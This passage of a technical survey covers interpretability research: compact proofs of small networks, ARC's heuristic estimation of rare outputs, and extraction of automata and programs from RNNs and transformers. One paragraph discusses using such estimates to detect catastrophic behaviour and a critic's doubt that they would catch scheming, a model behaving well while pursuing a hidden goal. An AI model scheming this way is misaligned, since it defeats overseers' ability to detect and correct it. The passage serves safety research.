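with φ running from −π to π. To see why, write θ for k(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which splits into a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry. The ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, and the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the other half is 2/3. The result is largest when c is a + b modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The model that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses four values of k and adds up the results.

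The proof bounds the error by splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and easy to treat separately. With |x| in place of the ReLU, the curve's slope is at most 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase the curve differs from the top of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. A rectangle of width w centred on its phase therefore adds at most w²/2 to the error. The slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass over the neurons gives a bound for all inputs. Extracting the phases and widths from the weights takes time proportional to the number of parameters, whereas brute force would run the whole MLP on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

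For the four values of k, the proved bound on the error is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues computed the true error by brute force and found it to be 3% to 5%. With 128 evenly spaced neurons, each centred on its phase, the same method would give a bound of about 18%. In the trained model, some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps. Neighbouring errors partly cancel, but they did not find a way to include this cancellation in the bound with little computation.

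An error bound of 48% shows that the sum is related to the integral, but it does not prove that the model adds correctly. The bound also covers only each neuron's main frequency. Averaging the points for a and b multiplies the result by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the main frequency gives a weak signal for some pairs. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond slightly to twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer for those pairs. This small response matters, because a formula without the cosine factor fits the model's logits better than one with it (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86).

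They repeated the analysis on 151 models from different random starts. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These 100 models used 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of those frequencies.

### Testing rival explanations of one network

Compact proofs can also help settle disagreements. Two groups of researchers had given different explanations of small networks that learn to combine permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third explanation, then turned it and one of the earlier two into proofs.

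The main example is S5, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network takes two reorderings, x and y, and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both. In the new explanation, each neuron is associated with a pair of vectors from a small set, and the reorderings only shuffle the vectors in that set. The score of an answer z therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes x. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when z is correct. Every pair of inputs produces the same 120 scores in a different order, so one run of an idealised network is enough to check all 14,400 pairs.

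The trained network only approximates this pattern. The verifier uses the explanation to build the idealised network and computes the right answer's margin over the alternatives. Then, for each pair of inputs, it bounds how far the trained network's logits could be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the pair counts as correct. The resulting bound on accuracy holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it will be lower because the idealised network will be far from the trained one.

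Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and this advantage should grow with the size of the group. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and proved nothing for about half. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. For the 55 networks without these departures, the average lower bound on accuracy was 91.7%.

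For the rival explanation, in which neurons take nearly constant values on certain families of permutations, the bound was 0 on every network. This doesn't show that the rival is false. Its observations about single neurons are correct, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues show that their own explanation implies them. But the rival doesn't specify how the neurons work together, so the proof has to assume the worst case. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also admit that turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves judgement, and that a cleverer translation might have given a better bound. So although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, an uninformative one is only weak evidence against it.

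Ablation experiments in this case could seem to support an explanation even when it was false. Earlier researchers had supported the rival explanation by intervening on the network's activations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that explanation could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it.

### Small errors that combine in the worst way

All these proofs lose accuracy because the explanation leaves out parts of the model. Each omitted part may have only a tiny effect, but the proof has to allow for all these effects adding up in a harmful direction.

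Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 values, each off by at most 0.01. The total could be off by as much as 10, but if the errors have random, unrelated signs, it will typically be off by about 0.32, which is about 32 times less. If 1,000 such neurons feed another layer of the same kind, the worst-case error becomes about 1,000 times the typical error, and after a third layer about 32,000 times. The same difficulty affected the composition theorem for transformer blocks.

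Gross and colleagues met this problem even in a one-layer model. The query-key scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the resulting table of scores is very close to a single pattern, which is about 600 times stronger than the next one. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, and each simplification leaves only a small remainder. But ruling out that the remainders reinforce one another requires multiplying them together, which is the work the proof is meant to avoid. Without that step, the error bound has to allow for reinforcement. It is then orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proved accuracy becomes trivial.

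Gross and colleagues suspect that it is often impossible to explain the remainders as well, because there may be no short reason why random errors don't build up. The errors may cancel by chance, and then the only way to prove that they cancel is to do the full calculation.

### Generating the proofs automatically

A more practical obstacle is that a researcher has to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this in principle. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers with one short list of active features. Once there is a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it can be applied to any model that has a crosscoder.

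The proof accumulates errors layer by layer, as the composition theorem does. Much of each layer's own error comes from interactions between features. For example, if one feature adds 1 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1, the ReLU returns 0. If the ReLU were applied to each feature separately, it would return 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

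The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations. In one tested layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

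The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The paper treats attention only in a preliminary way and leaves layer normalisation to future work. It also uses GPT-4o to describe each feature in plain English, but the proof depends only on the weights of the model and the crosscoder, not on these descriptions.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on this idea since at least 2022 and calls it heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated unless the explanation gives a reason to connect them. For the sum of 1,000 small errors, the estimate would be about 0.32, while a proof has to allow for 10. The estimate can be wrong, and researchers may have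 to revise it after a later calculation.

For example, suppose the two inputs of the small network f are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference x1 − x2 is then normal with variance 2, so the average of ReLU(x1 − x2) is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The other two terms average to 0, so the average of f is 0.98 × 0.564 ≈ 0.553. This calculation uses no samples, while an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.008.

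The answer is exact because the inputs to the first layer's neurons are exactly normally distributed. In later layers they are only approximately normal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that passes the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes longer.

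For networks of width n and fixed depth, they prove that their best method reaches a small enough target error about n times faster than sampling, up to constant factors. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was even greater for rare events. But all these networks have random, untrained weights, and the theorem bounds only the average error over such networks, so it doesn't guarantee the method's accuracy on any particular network.

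The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that trained networks will be easier, because they have more structure to exploit. In 2025 it reorganised its research around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture set out in its *Competing with sampling*. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must work by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0, but the algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. It may account for those 100 outputs in its estimate, but it must not assume that the rest are similar.

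One could cheat by simply writing the average into the explanation. A compact proof prevents this because its verifier checks every claim. ARC's version requires the average in many randomly chosen contexts, too many for a short explanation to list. ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations, which may be as large and as opaque as the network. This makes its work different from most interpretability research, although *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

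The intended use is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are assumed to be independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18, which sampling could confirm only with about 10^18 runs. But the conditions might always occur together for a reason the explanation misses, a possibility that a proof would have to allow for. The true probability would then be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

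The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is to build an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure, then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This depends heavily on finding the right explanation, which ARC proposes to build alongside the model during training, using a comparable amount of compute. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that such a search would reliably pick out scheming, where a model behaves well while pursuing a hidden goal. Scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, so something would have to direct the search toward explaining it rather than countless other irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to ARC claimed in reply that most of these questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, but conceded that the critic may not find those answers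 more comforting.

A comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* asks for a less ambitious version of the programme that would test the assumptions behind statistical analyses of models instead of aiming at a universal theory of interpretability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept the larger goal. *Returning to ARC* describes the executive director's plan to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. ARC has also opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms. The contest again uses random MLPs.

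## Extracting automata and code from recurrent networks

Compact proofs start from an explanation that a person has already found. Since about 1990, researchers have also tried to obtain readable descriptions of networks automatically, and they began with recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers called its hidden state. At every step it applies the same two functions:

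h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

y_t = g(h_t)

Here x_t is the new symbol, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. A finite automaton works the same way, except that it has a fixed list of states instead of a vector with infinitely many possible values. If the hidden vectors fall into a few groups that behave alike, each group can become a state of an automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), early researchers recovered automata by clustering hidden vectors this way, and Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden states to correspond to the automaton.

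### A network that almost computes parity

Parity is a convenient example. The task is to output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. An automaton needs two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 0 leaves the state alone and reading a 1 switches it. An RNN can do the same with a single hidden number that starts at 0:

h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t) − 2 ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t − 1)

The output is 1 if h_t is above 0.5. When h is 1 and the next symbol is 1, the update gives 2 − 2 = 0, as it should.

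Training seldom produces a weight of exactly 2. If it produces 1.9, a 0 still leaves h unchanged, but a 1 now turns h into 1 − 0.9h.

| Ones read | h | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | 0.551 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.504 | 1 | 0 |

This network outputs 1 on any string with 30 or more ones. It agrees with the two-state automaton on every string of fewer than 30 symbols, more than a billion strings, but the two are not equivalent. The smallest automaton that matches the network exactly has 30 states.

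### Learning an automaton from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) builds its method on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* constructs an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is accepted. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton classifies every string correctly, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

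Membership queries are easy to answer, because one can simply run the RNN on the string. For the parity network, count an output of 1 as "accept":

| String | RNN's answer | State in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Reject | Even |
| 0 | Reject | Even |
| 1 | Accept | Odd |
| 10 | Accept | Odd |
| 11 | Reject | Even |

L* creates a new state only when the answers require one. Here the string 1 needs its own state because the RNN accepts it and rejects the empty string. After these five queries, both states have a transition for each symbol, and L* proposes the two-state automaton.

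To answer the equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden vectors into cells and treat each cell as a state. They then explore this partition and the proposed automaton side by side. At first there is only one cell. They pair it with "even" because the RNN starts in that cell and the automaton starts in "even". After reading a 1, the automaton is in "odd" but the RNN is still in the same cell, so that cell is now paired with two states.

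Either the automaton or the partition must be wrong. To find out which, the program looks for an ending that the automaton accepts from one of the two states and rejects from the other, adds it to both strings, and runs the RNN on both. If the RNN and the automaton classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to add states. Otherwise the cell is too coarse and the program splits it. In the parity case, the empty ending is enough. The RNN rejects the empty string and accepts 1, as the automaton does, so the program splits the cell halfway between h = 0 and h = 1.

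The exploration starts again with two cells. From h = 0, a 1 leads to h = 1 in the upper cell, and another 1 leads to h = 0.1 in the lower cell. Every cell now has one partner, so the program accepts the automaton.

### Why acceptance is not a proof

For the network with weight 1.9, that answer is wrong. The program computes a cell's transitions from the first hidden vector that reaches it and uses them for the whole cell, so it never follows 0.1 any further. Weiss and colleagues state that even when the partition and the automaton agree, the RNN may not be equivalent to either. They consider exact comparison likely to be intractable.

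A proof would have to show that each symbol sends every point of a cell into a single cell, and that all points in a cell give the same output. With a weight of exactly 2, two cells suffice, one from 0 to 0.4 and the other from 0.6 to 1. A 0 leaves both in place, a 1 swaps them by turning h into 1 − h, and the starting point lies in the lower cell. By induction, the automaton is right about strings of any length. With a weight of 1.9, a 1 sends the upper cell to the range 0.1 to 0.46, which extends past the lower cell's limit of 0.4. No other choice of cells would work, because the automaton is then wrong about some strings.

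Testing can also prove that two automata are equivalent if the number of states has a known limit. If two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. For the parity automaton and the 30-state machine that matches the network, this bound is 30 symbols, and they first disagree at that length. For a trained RNN, though, the number of states is usually unknown and may be infinite.

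### What L* extraction found

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of RNN that use gates to control how much of the old state they keep at each step. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, they extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, the method accepted an automaton for exactly the language used in training. Most of the other runs reached the 30-second limit, though the last automaton proposed usually agreed with the RNN on more than 99% of sampled strings.

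In one of the 54 runs, the program accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, but the automaton matched the network poorly. The same kind of mistake occurred in the parity example.

An older method (Omlin and Giles, 1996) fixes the partition in advance by dividing each hidden dimension into equal intervals. Even two intervals per dimension give 2^50 cells for the smallest of these networks. After 1,000 seconds, the extraction was still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states.

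In L* extraction, every counterexample is real, because the program has run the RNN on it. The automaton also never has more states than the smallest one that matches the RNN, because the RNN treats the strings behind any two states differently. The method is therefore good at exposing flaws in RNNs. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the LSTM wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

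It was much less successful at describing that LSTM. After about three minutes L* had produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

### States that merge during training

An RNN can also develop a clean automaton by itself. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 ReLU units on every parity string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They gave each string its own state and merged two states when their strings produced the same hidden vector. The automaton first grew into a tree that fitted the training strings. As the training error reached zero, branches merged until the automaton was finite, and at that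 point the network also became accurate on longer strings. It made practically no errors on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

They explain the merging by continuity. If two nearby hidden vectors should produce the same outputs from then on, moving them closer together is sometimes the fastest way to reduce the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged in their experiment had identical future outputs.

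If two hidden vectors are exactly equal, merging them is safe for strings of any length, because f gives the same result for both on any further input. Merging vectors that are only close needs a further argument. In the network with weight 1.9, 0 and 0.1 seem close enough to merge, but reading 28 more ones separates them. The accuracy at 10,000 symbols is strong evidence, but it comes from testing and is not a proof.

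### From hidden states to Python

An automaton with thousands of states is hardly more readable than the network it came from. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a program that trains an RNN on a task and converts what the network has learned into a few lines of Python.

MIPS first searches for the smallest RNN that reaches perfect test accuracy. Of the benchmark's 62 tasks, 16 needed a network with only one hidden number, and the largest network had 81.

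MIPS then simplifies the weights. Multiplying the hidden vector by an invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the neighbouring weights compensate, so a trained network is usually a scrambled version of a simpler one. MIPS looks for a matrix that separates the hidden numbers from one another as much as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For the sum of the last five inputs, the resulting program stored those inputs and added them up, whereas skipping this step gave a program full of constants such as 472 and 480. The change of coordinates preserves the function apart from numerical error, but the rounding can alter it slightly.

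MIPS next searches the hidden vectors for integers or bits. Suppose a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden numbers, the points may form a slanted grid, or lattice. MIPS then compares the volumes of the cells that the points span, much as it compares gaps in one dimension. Real points are noisy, so it tries many tolerances and keeps the grid with the shortest description.

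Bits appear as tight clusters, four for two bits and eight for three. The clusters are unlabeled, so MIPS tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three.

Once the hidden states are discrete, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. This is called symbolic regression. If a table of integers is linear, rounding the fitted coefficients is enough. Otherwise MIPS tries all formulas of up to six symbols and accepts one that fits 100 data points. For parity, the heart of the resulting program is

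next_a = a ^ b

where a is the stored bit, b is the new symbol and ^ is XOR. For adding two binary numbers, whose digits c and d arrive one pair at a time, the program has two formulas:

next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = b + c + d > 1

Here a is the output digit and b is the carry. This is the method taught in school, and MIPS recovered it from the weights without any example of code.

### What MIPS solved

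A task counted as solved if the Python program was 100% accurate on it.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved by MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo | 19 |
| Solved by MIPS only | 13 |
| Solved by GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 |
| Solved by neither | 19 |

The tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition and running parity. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts per task but received only a few short lists of numbers, whereas the RNNs trained on thousands of examples at every step. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, so we can't infer from this comparison how a current model would do.

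Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that an RNN had learned perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures happened during extraction. Some networks were nearly automata, but noise caused a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no short formula fitted. Others stored information as continuous quantities, with no grid or clusters to find, as in the tasks of finding the most frequent number so far. MIPS extracted a program for adding numbers in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and one for keeping a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

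None of these programs comes with a proof that it matches the network. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the binary adder program adds correctly, but not that it matches the network. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, although the published code fixes the length at ten digits. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of inputs of that length, so running the network and the program on all of them would have proved that they agree. The search for a network already used test batches of 65,536 samples, a sixteenth of that number.

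Proving that an extracted program performs the task correctly is different from proving that it matches the network. On ten-symbol strings, the hidden states of the parity network with weight 1.9 form two groups, one below 0.35 and one above 0.7. Treating each group as one value of a bit gives the XOR program, which computes parity correctly for strings of any length. The program is therefore more accurate than the network, but it doesn't match the network's behavior on longer strings.

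### Larger inputs and state-space models

L* needs a separate transition for every symbol, which is impossible if the inputs are vectors of real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead extract automata whose transitions can each cover a whole set of inputs, such as an interval. (These lattices are ordered collections of sets, unrelated to the grids in MIPS.) Their method is passive, meaning that it learns from recorded examples without choosing new queries. They test it against an earlier extraction method on the Tomita grammars, but do not prove equivalence.

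A similar difficulty arises with agents that see only part of their surroundings and rely on an RNN for memory. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network to imitate such an agent, with memory limited to a chosen number of states. Earlier methods rounded each hidden number separately, so the number of possible states grew exponentially with the number of hidden values. Fixing the number of states avoids this, but imitation training does not guarantee that the second network always acts as the original agent would. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the RNN and its training to make extraction easier. It uses the RNN only to obtain an accurate transducer, an automaton that turns one string into another.

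State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network, and some of them compete with transformers as language models. In the basic form, both the update and the output are linear:

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t

Some of the RNNs in MIPS already had this form, apart from added constants. In the RNN that summed the last five inputs, for example, f and g were both linear. MIPS therefore extracted code from a trained state-space model, though one whose hidden state had only five numbers.

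*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, from automaton to network. It proves that a state-space model can reproduce any Moore machine, an automaton with an output for each state. The construction gives each state its own coordinate, so for parity "even" is (1, 0) and "odd" is (0, 1). The state matrix A is fixed as the identity, and the input matrix B adds the difference between the new state's vector and the old one's. Reading a 1 in "even" adds (−1, 1), which gives "odd".

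The equivalence is exact, but the amount to add depends on the current state, so the input must contain that state as well as the symbol, and something outside the linear model must supply it. Without the state as an input, a linear model cannot compute parity. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so if it is 1 for the strings 01 and 10, it must be 2 for 11, not 0.

Fishell and colleagues also trained state-space models from random starting weights on controllers from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that build controllers from logical specifications. These models needed orders of magnitude more data than automata learning, and they failed to learn the state structure. If that holds more widely, an extraction method may find no clean states, even in a model that gets most answers right. Initializing the models from an automaton made training two to five times faster on a harder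 version of the task.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) addresses MIPS's trouble with continuous quantities by changing the network. Its Discrete Transformer is gradually forced to make discrete internal choices during training, which makes it easier to fit formulas afterwards. The method performs about as well as MIPS on shared discrete tasks and also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values. These are measured results on networks designed for extraction, and ordinary transformers are not constrained to make discrete choices.

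## Extracting programs from transformers

A recurrent network updates a single hidden state as it reads, and extraction methods can group that state's values. A transformer has no such state, because its attention heads look back over the whole text at every position. Researchers have still found two ways to extract programs from ordinary trained transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate a small model's weights into code that computes the same thing, then delete and simplify lines until a person can read the result. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use a language model to write candidate Python functions for each attention head and keep those that score best.

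### A programming language shaped like a transformer

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language whose operations are modeled on those of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, published it in 2021. Tan and colleagues mention a compiler, Tracr, that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. So transformers can run such programs, but this doesn't show whether training ever produces one.

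There is indirect evidence that it does. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. If the model succeeds on longer inputs because it learned the short program, someone should be able to extract that program from the weights.

Huang and colleagues extract programs in their own dialect, called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). Each position in the text starts with two variables. One, token, is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is there, and the other, pos, marks the position in the same way. A program builds new variables with four operations:

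- **select** scores every pair of positions. If q(i) and k(j) are variables at positions i and j, the score is q(i)ᵀ A k(j) for some matrix A. This is the query-key side of an attention head.
- **aggregate** turns scores into weights with softmax and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions. This is how a head combines information.
- **element_wise_op** applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
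- **project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible output.

A three-line program can find the most frequent letter in a string. It aggregates `token` with equal weights, which for "bab" gives 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. A `project` line uses each letter's share as its score, and the last line picks the letter with the highest score. Earlier dialects of RASP do not use softmax, so they cannot directly copy a real attention head.

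### Translating the weights exactly

The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the stream at position i is E t_i + P p_i, where t_i and p_i are the values of token and pos, and the matrices E and P hold the model's learned vectors for tokens and positions. Let M be the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights. The score between positions i and j is then

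(E t_i + P p_i)ᵀ M (E t_j + P p_j),

which multiplies out to

t_iᵀ(EᵀME)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀMP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀME)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀMP)p_j.

Each term becomes one select line. The matrix EᵀME has one entry for each pair of tokens, giving the amount that pair adds to the score. A reader can look up an entry without knowing the model's internal coordinates, and the size of the matrix doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream.

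The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions, so the program needs two aggregate lines for it. The program copies the whole MLP as one element-wise operation. For a model with one layer and one head, the complete program has 13 lines.

Layer normalisation would prevent this splitting because it divides the stream by a quantity that depends on all the terms. The theorem therefore assumes that every normalisation is linear, meaning that it subtracts the mean and multiplies by fixed numbers. Huang and colleagues prove that any GPT-2-style transformer with this property has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and their proof shows how to construct it. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to meet the assumption with little loss of performance.

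The exact program is usually far too long to read. Each variable stands for one route through the network, such as "token, then head 2, then head 3", and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer keeps every existing variable, adds four new variables for each one (one per head), and adds one more for the MLP. The two starting variables become 11 after the first layer, 56 after the second and 281 after the third. A head needs a select line for each pair of variables, so each head in the fourth layer needs 281², or 78,961. By the paper's formula, the full four-layer program has 331,700 lines.

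### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection and train the gates so that as many as possible close while the model's output probabilities stay near the original ones. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the value that passed through it. During the same training, they replace each layer normalisation with a linear version, whose scale they also learn. To avoid writing out the full program, they start with connections between whole heads and MLPs, then split the remaining connections into separate routes, and finally into pairs of query and key variables.

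They also try to split each MLP into several single-input functions, which are easier to interpret. These functions are newly trained to imitate the MLP, so this step is another approximation. It also makes the starting program longer. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter, the program grows to 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduces to three. The program for a one-layer model of the same task starts at 56 lines and ends as an equivalent three-line program.

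The last stage replaces learned parts with entries from a small library. For example, the matrix k==q gives a high score when the key equals the query, and k==q-1 picks out the preceding position. The function "harden" turns the largest entry of a vector into 1 and the rest into 0. In the published programs, library entries replace 34% of the select, 30% of the project and 19% of the MLP operations. The others remain learned matrices or functions, some rounded to whole numbers, and a person has to work out their meaning from heat maps and sample inputs.

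To test a program, Huang and colleagues run it and the original model on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if both make the same prediction at every position that the task scores. They call decompilation successful if at least 90% of inputs match, a threshold they chose by common sense. This test measures same-decision equivalence on sampled inputs.

How lenient this threshold is depends on the task. If a program agreed with the model on 99.9% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would match only 86% of 150-token outputs. For a task with a one-token answer, a 90% match means one answer in ten differs. The average match over all the decompiled models was 95%. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold, to 80% and 86%, once library entries had replaced their learned parts.

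### A program for nested brackets

One of the test languages consists of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep. At each position, the model has to give the set of symbols that could come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a one-layer model with two heads:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | Computes each symbol's share of the text so far. The empty list means that all positions get equal weight. |
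| `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` | Turns the shares into one score for each symbol |
| `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` | Passes each score to the output unchanged |
| `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` | Allows every symbol whose score is positive |

The program finds the depth of nesting by comparing the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the start marker. Every string begins with one start marker, so the marker's share is 1 divided by the length so far. If the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by three times the marker's share, the depth is three. The bracket shares alone do not give the depth, since a string that is half opening brackets could have any length.

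| Text so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Opening, end |
| ( | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | Opening, closing |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | Closing |
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Opening, end |

The second line is still a small neural network because nothing in the library could replace it. Huang and colleagues fed it sample inputs and found that it allows an opening bracket only if the depth is below four, a closing bracket only if the depth is above zero, and the sequence to end only if the depth is zero.

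A simple formula could apply the rule for opening brackets at any length. One such formula multiplies the marker's share by 3.5, subtracts the opening share and adds the closing share. The result is positive at depth three and negative at depth four. But the gap between the two results shrinks as the string grows, and one cannot tell from the samples whether the learned function still distinguishes the two depths in strings of 10,000 brackets.

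On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the original model is right 98.3% of the time. The program is right on almost every string tested and matches the model on 99%. Some of the mismatches are therefore probably strings that the model gets wrong and the program gets right, which would make the program more accurate at checking brackets but slightly less faithful to the model.

Programs with two attention steps can also be short. One model copies lists in which no number occurs twice. Its program first labels each position with the number just before it. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23. The program finds the position labelled 23, which holds 6, and writes 6. Interpretability researchers already knew this pattern from language models, where they call it an induction head, but the pipeline recovered it automatically. The same few lines cover lists of any length,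 whereas a circuit for the task would need connections to every position where the next number might be.

An extracted program describes a model at one point in its training. A related model copies strings in which individual symbols can repeat but pairs of adjacent symbols cannot. The program extracted after 3,300 training steps compared the current symbol and the previous one separately and added the two scores. By the end of training, the MLP had begun to combine three adjacent symbols into one variable, and the extracted program matched on that variable instead, although the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

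### Which models yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained models of one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that performed best on the longer inputs. They counted a model as handling longer inputs if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Tasks | Model copes with longer inputs | Successfully decompiled |
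|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithmic tasks | Yes | 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks | No | 0 |
| 14 formal languages | Yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | No | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures are binary addition, copying strings with many repeats, and parity, which a two-state automaton solves. The best parity model was right on 94% of short strings but only 63% of the longest, where guessing would give about 50%.

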